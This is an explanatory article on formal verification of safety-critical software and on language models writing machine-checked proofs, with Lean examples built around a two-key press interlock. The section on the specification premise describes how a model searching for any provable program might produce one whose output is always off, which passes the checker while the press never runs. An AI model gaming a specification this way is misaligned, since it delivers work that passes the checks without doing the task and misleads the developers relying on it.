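# Using AI to write machine-checked proofs for high-consequence software

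## What it means to prove a program correct, and why it is rare

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to establish that a computer program meets a written specification for every input it could receive. Engineers have mostly reserved it for high-consequence systems, whose failure could cause mass death, loss of control over a weapon, or harm on a similar scale. Typical examples are flight controls, reactor protection and secure military communications. People write the proofs in a formal language and a computer checks every step, which makes the proofs very reliable but very slow to write. For decades, only a few projects completed such proofs for software of substantial size. Since 2023, large language models have begun to write them as well. How much this helps depends on what a proof of a program consists of and what it leaves unproved.

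### Specification, implementation, proof and checker

The specification states precisely, in a formal language, what the program must and must not do. The proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the implementation, the program itself, meets the specification. A separate program, the checker, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of the logic, so nobody has to trust the proof's author or understand the argument. Someone still has to read the specification carefully, because the checker cannot determine whether it describes the right behavior. *The Proof*, a page by the research group Trustworthy Systems about the operating-system kernel it verified, warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

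Unlike a proof, a passing test shows only that the program gave the expected result for one input. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear components of US nuclear weapons, has long made this argument about its own control software. Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues write in *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls* that testing can ensure that a device functions but cannot ensure the absence of failure.

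### An interlock with two keys

A small example makes the difference concrete. Take an interlock on a hazardous machine, say an industrial press, that needs two operators with a key each. Turning a key sets that key's timer to 10, and each timer counts down by one per step. The press has power only while both timers are above zero and the controller has no latched fault, meaning a fault that it keeps on record once a sensor has reported it. Here is the whole controller in Lean, which is both a programming language and a tool for writing proofs:

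```lean
structure State where
  timerA : Nat
  timerB : Nat
  fault  : Bool

structure Input where
  keyA  : Bool
  keyB  : Bool
  fault : Bool

def start : State := { timerA := 0, timerB := 0, fault := false }

def step (s : State) (i : Input) : State :=
  { timerA := if i.keyA then 10 else s.timerA - 1,
    timerB := if i.keyB then 10 else s.timerB - 1,
    fault  := i.fault || s.fault }

def output (s : State) : Bool :=
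  s.timerA > 0 && s.timerB > 0 && !s.fault

def run : List Input → State
  | []          => start
  | now :: past => step (run past) now
```

`State` is what the controller stores, and `Input` is the signals it receives at one step. `step` computes the next state from the current state and the new input. `||` means "or", so the fault record becomes true if a fault arrives now or arrived earlier. `output` determines whether the press has power. `run` takes the list of all inputs so far, newest first, and computes the resulting state.

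The specification consists of two theorems:

```lean
theorem output_needs_both_keys (h : List Input) :
    output (run h) = true →
      (h.take 10).any (·.keyA) = true ∧ (h.take 10).any (·.keyB) = true

theorem fault_keeps_output_off (h : List Input) :
    h.any (·.fault) = true → output (run h) = false
```

In `output_needs_both_keys`, the arrow means "implies", `h.take 10` picks out the latest ten steps, and `any` is true when at least one of them has the property in brackets. The theorem means that if the output is on, someone turned key A and someone turned key B, each within the last ten steps. `fault_keeps_output_off` means that one fault anywhere in the history keeps the output off. The opening `(h : List Input)` matters most because it makes each theorem a claim about every possible history, however long.

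Testing the same claims exhaustively would mean trying every sequence of inputs. Each step has eight possible input combinations, because each key is turned or not and a fault arrives or not. Ten steps allow 8¹⁰ sequences, a little over a billion. Twenty steps allow about 10¹⁸, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need 36 years.

A proof gets through all of them with induction: show that a statement holds at the start, then show that one step cannot break it. A statement that survives in this way is an invariant. For the fault record, the invariant is that the record is true exactly when some input in the history carried a fault, and Lean needs only a few lines to prove it:

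```lean
theorem fault_latched (h : List Input) :
    (run h).fault = h.any (·.fault) := by
  induction h with
  | nil => rfl
  | cons now past ih => simp [run, step, ih]
```

The words after `by` are tactics, commands that each carry out one or more steps of the proof. `induction` splits the claim into two cases, the empty history (`nil`) and a history with one more step (`cons`). `rfl` proves a claim whose two sides compute to the same value. `simp` rewrites the claim using the definitions it is given and `ih`, the assumption that the claim held one step earlier. Since `output` requires the fault record to be false, `fault_keeps_output_off` follows.

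For the timers, the proof requires the invariant that if a timer reads *t* and *t* is above zero, someone last turned that key exactly 10 − *t* steps ago. A new turn sets the timer to 10, and 10 − 10 is zero steps ago. Any other step lowers a running timer by one and moves the turn one step further back. A running timer reads at least 1, so the turn was at most nine steps ago, inside the ten-step window. The weaker statement that a running timer means a key turn in the last ten steps is also true, but its truth at one step isn't enough to prove it at the next, when the turn may have left the window. Much of the skill in program proof is finding true statements that, like this invariant, are stronger than the theorem.

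This controller has only 242 possible states (eleven readings for each timer, with or without a fault), so a computer could check them all without a hand-built invariant. Model checkers do this well for small machines. The approach becomes impractical when the state includes memory, queues or long numbers, whereas proof by hand-built invariants does not depend on the number of states.

Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so `0 - 1` is 0. If a C programmer kept the timers in unsigned bytes and wrote the same subtraction, the result would be 255. One step after start-up, with nobody near the keys, both timers would be above zero and the press would have power. The Lean proof would still be valid, but it would not cover the C program. That would take a further proof that the C code behaves as the Lean model does.

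### Two kinds of tool

In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, a person or a model writes the proof as a series of tactics. The assistant turns these into a detailed proof object, which a small component called the kernel accepts or rejects. People can state almost any mathematical claim this way and try to prove it, but someone has to supply the argument.

An annotation-based verifier requires less work from the developer than a proof assistant does. The developer adds contracts to the code that specify what must be true when a function starts, what must be true when it returns, and what stays true on each pass through a loop. The tool converts the code and contracts into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver succeeds, the developer doesn't have to write a proof. Otherwise, the developer adds hints and tries again, sometimes without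 much idea of why the solver failed. The result also depends on the solver and the conversion code being correct, and both are far larger than a proof assistant's kernel.

| Tool | Kind | In brief |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | proof assistant | Programming language and prover in one, with a very large library of formal mathematics |
| Rocq | proof assistant | The system in which the CompCert compiler was both written and proved |
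| Isabelle | proof assistant | The system behind the proofs of the seL4 kernel |
| Dafny | annotation-based verifier | A language with contracts built in, which compiles to several mainstream languages |
| Verus | annotation-based verifier | Checks contracts on programs in Rust, a language with strong memory safety |
| SPARK | annotation-based verifier | A restricted form of the language Ada, with contracts, in use in aerospace and defence |
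| Frama-C | annotation-based verifier | Checks C code against contracts in comments |

Sandia uses both kinds, and its work shows the trade-off between them. *Verification of Digital Numerics for High Consequence Systems* (Pollard, 2024) describes an attempt to verify a Kalman filter, a routine that estimates a changing quantity from noisy sensor readings. Pollard's group began with small versions in one to three dimensions and verified some of them with the Verified Software Toolchain, a logic for C programs inside Rocq. Pollard judged this approach infeasible for the real code, and the group turned to Frama-C. Frama-C handled memory safety well but was less effective for scheduling and for floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic computers usually use for fractions.

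### What seL4 and CompCert proved

seL4 was one of two projects that persuaded many people that practical software could be proved correct. It is an operating-system kernel, the part of the system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in Isabelle that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C do what an abstract specification prescribes and nothing else.

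Klein and colleagues described the kernel in three layers. At the top, the abstract specification gives the effect of each request a program can make to the kernel. Below it, the executable specification fixes the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is the bottom layer. A lower layer refines a higher one if every move it can make matches a move that the higher layer allows. They proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. Their model lets user programs do anything, so the theorem covers buggy and malicious programs as well as well-behaved ones. It implies, among other things, that the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer and always finishes handling a request, assuming that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware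 work correctly.

The individual theorems inside such a proof often look modest. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one about capabilities, the tokens that give a seL4 program access to an object. It has the form {P} C {Q}, which means that if P holds before the operation C runs, Q holds afterwards. Here C swaps two capabilities between their slots, and the theorem guarantees that if the kernel had no dangling pointers before the swap, it has none afterwards. A dangling pointer is a reference to memory that no longer holds the expected contents. The human proof takes three steps but relies on lemmas that others had already proved. Klein and colleagues needed more than 150 invariants in all, and had to prove that every kernel operation preserves each of them.

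The C proof exposed 144 defects in a kernel that already ran. These were in addition to 16 that student projects and work on moving the kernel to another processor had found before the proof had properly started. Most of the 144 were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that nobody had updated after a change, and many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The seL4 project reports that more than 15 years of testing and use since then have produced no functional-correctness defect in the verified code. The project has an interest in this record, but its account is specific enough to be informative. Over the same period, the developers found defects in configurations without proofs, and small ones in the start-up code and in their assumptions about hardware and compilers. These discoveries suggest that people were looking for defects.

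CompCert addresses one of the assumptions in the 2009 seL4 proof. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and a bug in it can spoil a program whose source is perfect. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes a compiler for a large subset of C whose main translation passes come with a proof in Rocq. Write S for the source program, C for the compiled code, and S ⇓ B for "S can run with observable behaviour B", where behaviour includes all input and output. The property he wants is

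S safe ⇒ (∀B, C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B)

If the source program can never do something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, then anything the compiled code does is something the source program could have done. Any fact about all behaviours of the source therefore also holds for the compiled code. The compiled code may not do everything the source program could, because C leaves some choices open, such as the order in which to evaluate parts of an expression, and the compiler may settle them.

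In a study quoted by the seL4 project, outside researchers tested CompCert and other C compilers with Csmith, a generator of random C programs. They found translation errors in the middle stages of every other compiler they tried. In the version of CompCert under development in early 2011, they found no wrong code after about six years of processor time. This result concerns the proved part of CompCert, which in Leroy's account did not include the parser, assembler or linker.

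### Why there are so few

seL4 and CompCert are small programs by commercial standards, but both took years of specialist labour. The seL4 team estimates that its proof took about 20 person-years, and CompCert took about three. Leroy classes 14% of CompCert's 42,000 lines of Rocq as compilation algorithms and 76% as correctness proof. IronRSL and IronKV, two distributed systems, took 3.7 person-years. Nanjing University's *Recent Research Progress* (2026) cites that figure in calling the human effort of formal proof prohibitive.

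He et al. divide the labour into writing the specification and constructing the proof, and note that each task requires expertise in theorem proving and knowledge of the system. Few people have both. The work also continues after the first proof. seL4's *Verified Configurations* explains that verification still takes more time than development, so the kernel runs on more kinds of hardware, and with more features, than the proofs cover.

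Cost is also disputed. In *Provable Security*, a presentation from the US Department of War's research and engineering office, Shull (2026) describes the belief that formal methods are prohibitively expensive and slow as one of the misconceptions holding them back. The other obstacles he lists are a shortage of experts in government and industry, the difficulty of fitting special tools into ordinary development, and the lack of policy that rewards adoption. Part of the disagreement arises because people are pricing different products. Shull's proposals include lighter ones, such as certificates of memory safety, that guarantee much less than what Klein and colleagues proved. He reports that a 2025 assessment of one defence product found benefits to cost, quality and schedule, but he gives no figures. The published figures for full functional correctness support the view that it is expensive.

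### Simple logic, strict requirements

Some software is better suited to proof than most. In *Formal Methods in PSAAP IV*, a public presentation from 2023, Armstrong describes the control systems that Sandia works on as mostly low in complexity and easy to analyse, "like a dishwasher", but with numerous, complex and strict requirements for safety, security and reliability. He calls this combination ideal for formal methods. A proof takes more work when the code is larger and more intricate, and it is more useful when more things must never go wrong. A phone's operating system is a poor candidate because it is large and intricate and has fewer such requirements.

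Morris Wright, Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods*, call the most important requirements "always/never" requirements, meaning that the system must always do one thing when it should and never do another when it should not. Testing cannot guarantee either. Both of the interlock's theorems concern "never" requirements.

Armstrong's stated goal is "One QED", a single connected proof from the system's requirements to the program that runs. Designers would turn the requirements into an executable specification of the whole system, then specifications of its components, then C code, and finally a compiled program, with a proof at each level that it agrees with the level above. A property proved at the top level, where the reasoning is easiest, would then also hold for the compiled program.

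Sandia had built much of this chain by 2023. As Morris Wright and colleagues describe it, analysts translate written requirements into a state machine by hand, use model checkers to show that the component's specification refines the system's, use Frama-C to show that the C code matches, and compile with CompCert. The chain is weakest at its ends, because no proof covers the translation from prose into a state machine, and CompCert's guarantee excludes the linker and the standard C library. Wright and colleagues add that an arbitrary technique applied to an arbitrary design will fail, so the design itself has to suit verification. Engineers outside the field tend to underrate this condition.

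Sandia National Laboratories has since committed more money to the problem. Its *Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign Whitepaper* (2024) sets out a seven-year, $45 million research portfolio. Numerical error is one of the open subjects. Rounding errors in earlier high-consequence systems have caused deaths, and Sandia's *Improving assurance of high-consequence systems using formal methods and automated reasoning* (2025) reports better techniques for bounding them across all possible inputs.

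Labour is another reason such proofs are rare. Morris Wright and colleagues expect that even code generated automatically from a specification will need changes for speed or size before anyone can deploy it, and each change can break the proof. Armstrong's list of research needs therefore includes using machine learning to find and repair proofs automatically.

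## Using AI to write proofs instead of putting AI in the system

Machine learning that finds and repairs proofs, as on Armstrong's list, would do its work at the developer's desk. The weapon or aircraft would still run an ordinary program. This makes it a very different proposal from installing a neural network in the control system, though people often discuss the two together as "AI in critical systems". The case for it fits into a short argument, in which steps 4 and 6 are conclusions and the others are premises:

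1. A language model works only before deployment. It produces a fixed program and a proof that the program meets a specification.
2. A checker that does not depend on the model accepts the proof only if the proof is valid.
3. The developers field the program only if the checker has accepted its proof, and they field it unchanged.
4. Therefore the fielded program meets the specification, however unreliable the model was.
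5. The specification covers everything that matters about the program's behaviour.
6. Therefore the fielded program behaves correctly in every way that matters.

When the model makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again, so its unreliability slows the work but does not let an incorrect proof through. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls proof writing one of the best uses of language models because, with a checker, it does not matter if they "hallucinate nonsense". However, the model may never find a proof, and then the developers have nothing to deploy. In December 2025, Kleppmann thought a human specialist still had to guide the process, and he expected that to change within a few years.

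The conclusion in step 4 also rests on assumptions. A checker can accept a false proof because of a bug or an extra axiom, and the program that runs must be the one the proof describes. Like the seL4 proof, most program proofs also assume correct hardware. Engineers could prove the microprocessor correct too, but that proof would rest on assumptions about physics, as Byron Cook, who leads the use of formal methods at Amazon's cloud business, points out in *The Great Security Update*, a late 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution.

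### Where the idea comes from

The idea of separating an untrusted writer from a trusted checker is much older than language models. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn conceived Automath, a formal language for mathematics, in 1968, and *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) calls it the first theorem prover. It had no automation, so the user supplied every detail of a proof and the computer only checked it.

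Many computer programs have bugs, so people need a reason to trust one that checks proofs. Barendregt and Wiedijk give de Bruijn's reason in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*. The logic has few rules, so the checking program can be short enough for a mathematician to read, even when the proof takes up several megabytes. Anyone who still doubts the result can check the proof with another program they trust. A proof assistant that allows such independent checking by a small program satisfies what Barendregt and Wiedijk call the de Bruijn criterion.

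The criterion works because a program can check mechanically whether a given text proves a given statement, even though no algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof. A language model suits the search for a proof because it can guess, and a wrong guess does no harm once the checker has rejected it.

Program proofs are also unpleasant to read. Barendregt and Wiedijk describe them as long and boring, full of nested case distinctions, and recall that formal methods once seemed to have failed because nobody would want to check such proofs by hand. By Kleppmann's count, the seL4 proof had about 23 lines for every line of C. People no longer have to check these proofs by hand because mechanical checkers can do it, and the hope now is that models will do most of the work of writing them.

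The idea reached software security in the 1990s as proof-carrying code, which *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed for operating systems. An application can run faster if part of it runs inside the operating system's kernel, but a stranger's program there could corrupt the whole machine. A digital signature would show who wrote the program but not that it was safe, because trustworthy people also make mistakes.

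In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, the consumer, who will run the code, publishes a safety policy that formally states what foreign code may do. The producer writes the machine code, marks it with loop invariants, and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The consumer then works through the code to compute a logical formula, the verification condition, which is true only if the code obeys the policy, and checks that the attached proof proves exactly this formula.

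Since the consumer computes the formula to be proved, the producer cannot substitute a proof of an easier claim. Most changes an attacker could make to the code or the proof cause the check to fail, and if the altered package still passes, the altered code is also safe. The consumer has to trust only its own policy and checking software. Necula reports that a naive implementation of the proof-checking rules, the central part of that software, takes a couple of pages of code.

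Necula tried the method on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants. Operating systems usually ran these in a restricted language that checked memory accesses as the filter ran. Necula wrote his filters by hand in machine instructions and proved them safe before they ran. They were ten times faster than equivalent filters in the restricted language, and the proofs added no work at run time.

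Necula doubted that the method would reach programs of realistic size as it stood. He had found his proofs with a very simple automatic prover, and the general problem of finding loop invariants made the producer's job hard. He hoped that compilers would learn to generate proofs alongside the code. Language models are a newer candidate for generating the proofs.

His setting was easier than a weapon or a reactor in one respect, because a single policy on which memory a program may access covered every packet filter. Each controller needs its own specification, so the consumer does a much larger share of the work.

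### What testing can and cannot show

A deployed learned component has no such proof. Its behaviour depends on many trained numbers, none of which a reviewer can check against a requirement. The main evidence that it works is how often it gave the right answer on test cases. That can be good evidence for ordinary error rates, but it cannot establish the much lower rates that high-consequence systems need.

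Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that such a clean record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons when *n* is above 30. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a disaster can claim only that the risk of one is probably below 1%.

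To claim a failure rate of one in a billion, a tester needs three billion trials without a failure, which takes 95 years at one trial per second. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion. If the engineers then change the program or retrain the network, they have a new system and must start the count again. The trials must also resemble what the system will meet in the field, which is hard to arrange for accidents nobody has seen.

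Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They worked out how long testers would expect to wait for just one failure:

| Copies under test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
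| 10,000 | 114 years |

Engineers have tried to get round this by fixing each bug as it appears, plotting the falling failure rate, and extrapolating. When Butler and Finelli did this with data from one experimental program, the predicted failure rate reached the target only after the removal of 23 bugs, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Another idea is to have several teams write the same program and use the majority output, so that the system fails only if most versions are wrong at once. If the versions fail independently, the calculated chance of system failure is very low. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

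Butler and Finelli found that the testing time becomes manageable in one case, when a system receives inputs very rarely and testers can run each input very quickly. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years. They think few real-time control systems qualify, and a flight control system, with ten or more inputs a second, does not.

The US Department of Defense's public safety criteria for nuclear weapons also use a limit of one in a billion per weapon lifetime, which applies to the probability of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals. For abnormal conditions such as an aircraft accident, a lightning strike or a fire on a ship, the limit is one in a million per credible event.

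These limits apply to the whole weapon, not just its software. Weapon designers rely heavily on passive physical features to meet them, so the criterion is not a required failure rate for a program. It does show why testing could not establish that a weapon meets the limits. Each trial would be an entire weapon lifetime, and the 3/*n* rule would require three billion of them without a detonation. Confidence has to come from reasoning about the design, and a proof about the software is one part of that reasoning.

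A proof doesn't give a one-in-a-billion figure either. Butler and Finelli write that software is "either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification", and a proof can establish which. The specification or the model of the hardware could still be wrong, and people can only estimate how likely that is. Butler and Finelli also admit that no experiment could show whether formal verification works better than voting at these failure rates. Anyone who prefers formal verification has to rely on extrapolation or argument.

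The 3/*n* rule limits what testing can show about conventional programs as much as it does for learned ones. For conventional programs, engineers can get around this limit by specifying what a program should do and proving that it does it.

### Tasks that nobody can specify

Some tasks have no specification that anyone can write. To prove that a program correctly finds vehicles in photographs, someone would first have to define, in terms of pixel values, which images contain a vehicle. Nobody knows how to do this, so engineers train neural networks on the many examples they have. Judging early-warning data is harder still, because whether radar and infrared readings indicate an attack may depend on the political situation, decoys, or a previously unrecorded natural event.

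Researchers can prove narrower facts about a trained network, for instance that slightly changing the brightness of one particular image will not change the label the network gives it, though that label may be wrong.

Grosof (2026) compares machine learning with automated reasoning, which draws conclusions by explicit logical rules, in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, a briefing for DARPA, the US military's research agency. He writes that machine learning applies broadly but makes errors and offers weak assurance, while automated reasoning offers high assurance but applies narrowly.

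Keeping learned components out of a system therefore has drawbacks. The designers can leave recognition and judgement to people, which is often the right choice when the next step is irreversible, but people also misread radar screens and may be too slow. An engineer who thinks a learned component would do the task better has a reasonable case for including it, but then has to work out how to limit the damage when it is wrong.

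### Guarding a learned component

Engineers can place a verified monitor between the learned component and the machine. The monitor is a small conventional program that blocks or replaces any output that breaks a rule. Engineers prove theorems about the monitor rather than the learned component.

The press interlock can play this part. Suppose a neural network watches the press through a camera and reports whether the area is clear of hands, and the press gets power only if both the interlock and the network allow it. The theorem about keys still holds:

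```lean
theorem guarded_needs_both_keys (h : List Input) (camera : Bool) :
    (output (run h) && camera) = true →
      (h.take 10).any (·.keyA) = true ∧ (h.take 10).any (·.keyB) = true := by
  intro on
  rw [Bool.and_eq_true] at on
  exact output_needs_both_keys h on.1
```

Here `camera` is the network's report. The theorem holds for both values of `camera`, so it needs no assumption about the network. If the power is on, the interlock's output must be on, and by the earlier theorem that requires two recent key turns. Even a network that produced random answers could not power the press without them.

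However, the proof doesn't guarantee that the network will notice a hand. If the network reports hands that aren't there, the press will stand idle. In Sandia's terms, the monitor enforces a "never" requirement and leaves the "always" requirement to the network. This works well for a press, which is safe when it is off, but less well for an aircraft in flight, which has no such safe state.

Commercial products already apply the same idea to language models. The Cognitive Revolution describes an Amazon service that turns a written policy, such as a company's HR handbook, into variables and logical rules, then checks an AI agent's output against them. The checking is rigorous, but translating natural language into rules leaves ambiguities that ordinary program verification does not have.

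DARPA's *CLARA* (2026), the web page for the programme that Grosof manages, describes this "tack-on" approach to safeguards as "importantly limited". The programme funds basic research into systems that use logical reasoning throughout, including inside the learned parts. Grosof points to earlier work that trained a neural network and a set of probabilistic rules together, using errors in the final answer to correct both. In his military targeting example, he wants the model itself to contain the rule against selecting a target too close to a school bus.

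The programme requires systems that are "fully verifiable" and have error rates no worse than the best existing systems. The time they need to reach an answer must not increase sharply as the amount of knowledge grows. Teams first have to combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning, and later at least two kinds of learning with one of reasoning. DARPA (2026) planned to start the work on 22 June 2026 and run it for two years, so even if it began on time, it is too early to judge.

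Grosof defines CLARA's verification as automatically checking the system's outputs by proving them. Such a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from the rules and the facts. The school-bus rule relies on a detector to identify an object as a school bus. If the detector mistakes the bus for a truck, the conclusion can be wrong even though the logic is correct.

Grosof expects to measure reliability by the area under the ROC curve, a statistic for how well a system ranks true cases above false ones, and to compare the result with that of systems built in the traditional way. CLARA could do well on that measure and still fail far more often than once in a billion. That may be good enough for logistics or wargaming, which are among its intended uses. DARPA also lists command and control, where whether it is good enough would depend heavily on what the system could do without a person's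 agreement. For a task that engineers can specify completely, like the interlock, a learned component would add a source of error and little benefit.

### The premise about the specification

The weakest premise in the argument for AI-written proofs is that the specification covers everything that matters. The interlock's specification, for example, doesn't require that the press ever run. If the `output` function always returned `false`, the press would never run, but the checker would still accept the proofs of both theorems, because no output would come on without the keys or after a fault.

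A human programmer probably wouldn't write this, because they would know what a press is for. A model that searches for any program with an acceptable proof might well produce it, because it is the easiest to prove. Programmers have always filled gaps in specifications with common sense, often without noticing. Developers can't count on that common sense when the code's writer is untrusted, so an omission that once did no harm can become a fault in the product.

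Cook, by contrast, argues that developers should specify only the properties they care about, such as that the system never records passwords in its logs, and let the programmer or the language model choose any implementation that has them. This makes sense for cloud software, where engineers can watch a system in use and add a property after an incident, but developers of a weapon control can't wait for an incident to reveal a missing property.

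Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to the specification. He thinks writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand, and that AI can help translate between formal and ordinary language. He calls the risk of losing some subtlety in translation manageable. He is writing about software in general, and the risk is harder to accept where the error rate has to be tiny.

Leaving the proof to a model may also remove a useful check on the definitions. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, argues that a readable proof can reveal a wrong definition because its steps won't follow the reasoning the reader expects. Someone who spends months proving an interlock correct would probably notice that the proof never uses the timers. If a model produces the proof overnight and nobody reads it, the omission could go unnoticed.

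This is easy to fix for the interlock. A third theorem could require the output to be on whenever both operators have just turned their keys and no fault has ever arrived, and the program that always returns `false` would not satisfy it. But the proofs of the first two theorems would have succeeded even if nobody had thought of the third.

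## How a language model finds a proof

Language models often get a proof wrong on the first attempt. The proof assistant then reports what failed or which goals remain, and the model uses that report to try again. The interlock's theorem about faults has a proof a few lines long, but `output_needs_both_keys` is harder to prove because the model has to find an invariant that isn't in the theorem's statement.

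### The loop

At every point in an unfinished proof, the proof assistant keeps a proof state: the goals that remain, each with the hypotheses available for proving it. A tactic turns one state into another, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Context Learning Agent for Formal Theorem-Proving*, write this as a search problem. Let O₀ be the starting state and T(O, a) the state that results from applying tactic a in state O. A proof is a sequence of tactics a₁, …, aₙ for which

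T(… T(T(O₀, a₁), a₂) …, aₙ) = ∅

where ∅ is the state with no goals. If a tactic doesn't apply, T gives an error state with a message. Any further tactic then gives another error, so the prover has to go back to an earlier state.

A program around the model, often called a harness, repeats these steps:

1. It puts the proof state into a prompt, usually with some definitions and lemmas from the project and a record of what has already failed.
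2. The model replies with a tactic or a whole proof.
3. The proof assistant runs the reply and returns new goals, an error message, or confirmation that no goals remain.
4. After an error, the harness adds the message to the next prompt and the model tries again.

The error message alone often gives the model too little information to fix a proof. Rocq's command line may report only that a rewrite found no matching term, and the model then has to guess whether it chose the wrong hypothesis, the wrong direction or the wrong earlier step. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that returns to the state just before the failing step and adds that state's goals and hypotheses to the message. The agent also temporarily skips the failing branch so that the model sees errors from later branches in the same round. Several branches that fail in the same way suggest that an earlier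 decision was wrong.

### Proving that the press needs both keys

The interlock's output is on only when both timers are above zero. The theorem therefore follows if a running timer always means that someone turned its key within the last ten steps. The two keys work alike, so key A will do. A model's first attempt might be:

```lean
theorem timerA_recent (h : List Input) :
    (run h).timerA > 0 → (h.take 10).any (·.keyA) = true := by
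  induction h with
  | nil => simp [run, start]
  | cons now past ih =>
    intro on
    cases key : now.keyA with
    | true  => simp [key]
    | false =>
      have down : (run (now :: past)).timerA = (run past).timerA - 1 := by
        simp [run, step, key]
      have recent := ih (by omega)
      simpa [key] using recent
```

`intro on` gives the name `on` to the assumption that the timer is running. `cases` splits the proof according to whether someone turns key A at the current step. `have` states an intermediate fact, and `omega` is an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic on whole numbers. Lean accepts everything except the last line. Slightly tidied, the proof state there is:

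```
ih   : (run past).timerA > 0 → (past.take 10).any (·.keyA) = true
key  : now.keyA = false
on   : (run past).timerA - 1 > 0
⊢ (past.take 9).any (·.keyA) = true
```

The line that begins with ⊢ is the goal. By the induction hypothesis `ih`, key A was turned in one of the latest ten inputs of `past`. The goal requires a turn in one of the latest nine, because the new input, in which nobody turned key A, takes one of the ten places. If the turn was in the oldest of the ten, that input is now the eleventh most recent and outside the window.

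The real controller can't get into this situation. A timer whose key someone turned nine steps ago reads 1, so it drops to 0 at the next step and the assumption `on` fails. But the hypothesis does not connect the timer's reading with the age of the turn. It is compatible with a timer that reads 5 and a turn nine steps ago. Changing the last line can't fix this, because the information isn't there. The model has to go back and prove a stronger statement, in which a reading of *k* means that the turn happened exactly 10 − *k* steps ago:

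```lean
theorem timerA_exact (h : List Input) :
    (run h).timerA > 0 →
      ∃ n i, n + (run h).timerA = 10 ∧ h[n]? = some i ∧ i.keyA = true := by
  induction h with
  | nil => simp [run, start]
  | cons now past ih =>
    intro on
    cases key : now.keyA with
    | true  => exact ⟨0, now, by simp [run, step, key], by simp, key⟩
    | false =>
      have down : (run (now :: past)).timerA = (run past).timerA - 1 := by
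        simp [run, step, key]
      obtain ⟨n, i, sum, found, turned⟩ := ih (by omega)
      exact ⟨n + 1, i, by omega, by simpa using found, turned⟩
```

`∃` means "there exists", and `h[n]? = some i` means that the history goes back at least *n* steps and that the input *n* steps ago was `i`. The statement uses the sum *n* + timer = 10 because Lean's subtraction stops at zero. With 10 − timer, the proof would also need the fact that a timer never exceeds 10.

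The induction now works because each step without a turn of key A adds one to *n* and subtracts one from the timer, so their sum stays at 10. This means *n* is at most 9 while the timer is running. The same argument for key B completes the proof, apart from some routine work with the definition of `output` and library lemmas about lists.

*ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure on a proof obligation from C code. A loop invariant guarantees that every array element before position *i* fits in a signed 32-bit integer. The goal is to prove the same bound for the element at position *j*, but the proof state includes only *j* ≤ *i*. The agent applied the invariant directly and got stuck on the goal *j* < *i*. It then split the proof into two cases. The invariant covers *j* < *i*, and for *j* = *i* another hypothesis contained the required bound under a defined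 name.

AutoRocq, an earlier agent, found the same split but never unfolded that definition, and spent the rest of its budget rewriting the address expression. This obligation was easier than the interlock in one respect, because the invariant came with the C code and the agent only had to use it properly.

### Searching one tactic at a time

In early systems, the model only predicted the next tactic, and a conventional search program did the rest. Sanchez-Stern, Saul and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Correctness Proofs with Neural Networks*, tested one such system, Proverbot9001, on theorems from the CompCert compiler. It proved 28% of them with the help of automatic solvers. The learned model alone proved 19.4% of 501 theorems, according to a survey table in Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*.

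Thakur and colleagues built COPRA, which used GPT-4 without any special training on proofs. COPRA follows one line of proof until it gets stuck, then backs up. It keeps a list of the tactics that have failed in each state and includes that list in the prompt. Even if Lean or Rocq accepts a tactic, COPRA rejects it when the new state contains every goal of an earlier state and no additional hypotheses, because the step makes no progress. On 244 competition-style mathematics problems in Lean, COPRA proved 26.6% with at most 60 queries per problem, while GPT-4 proved 13.5% when asked once for a whole proof.

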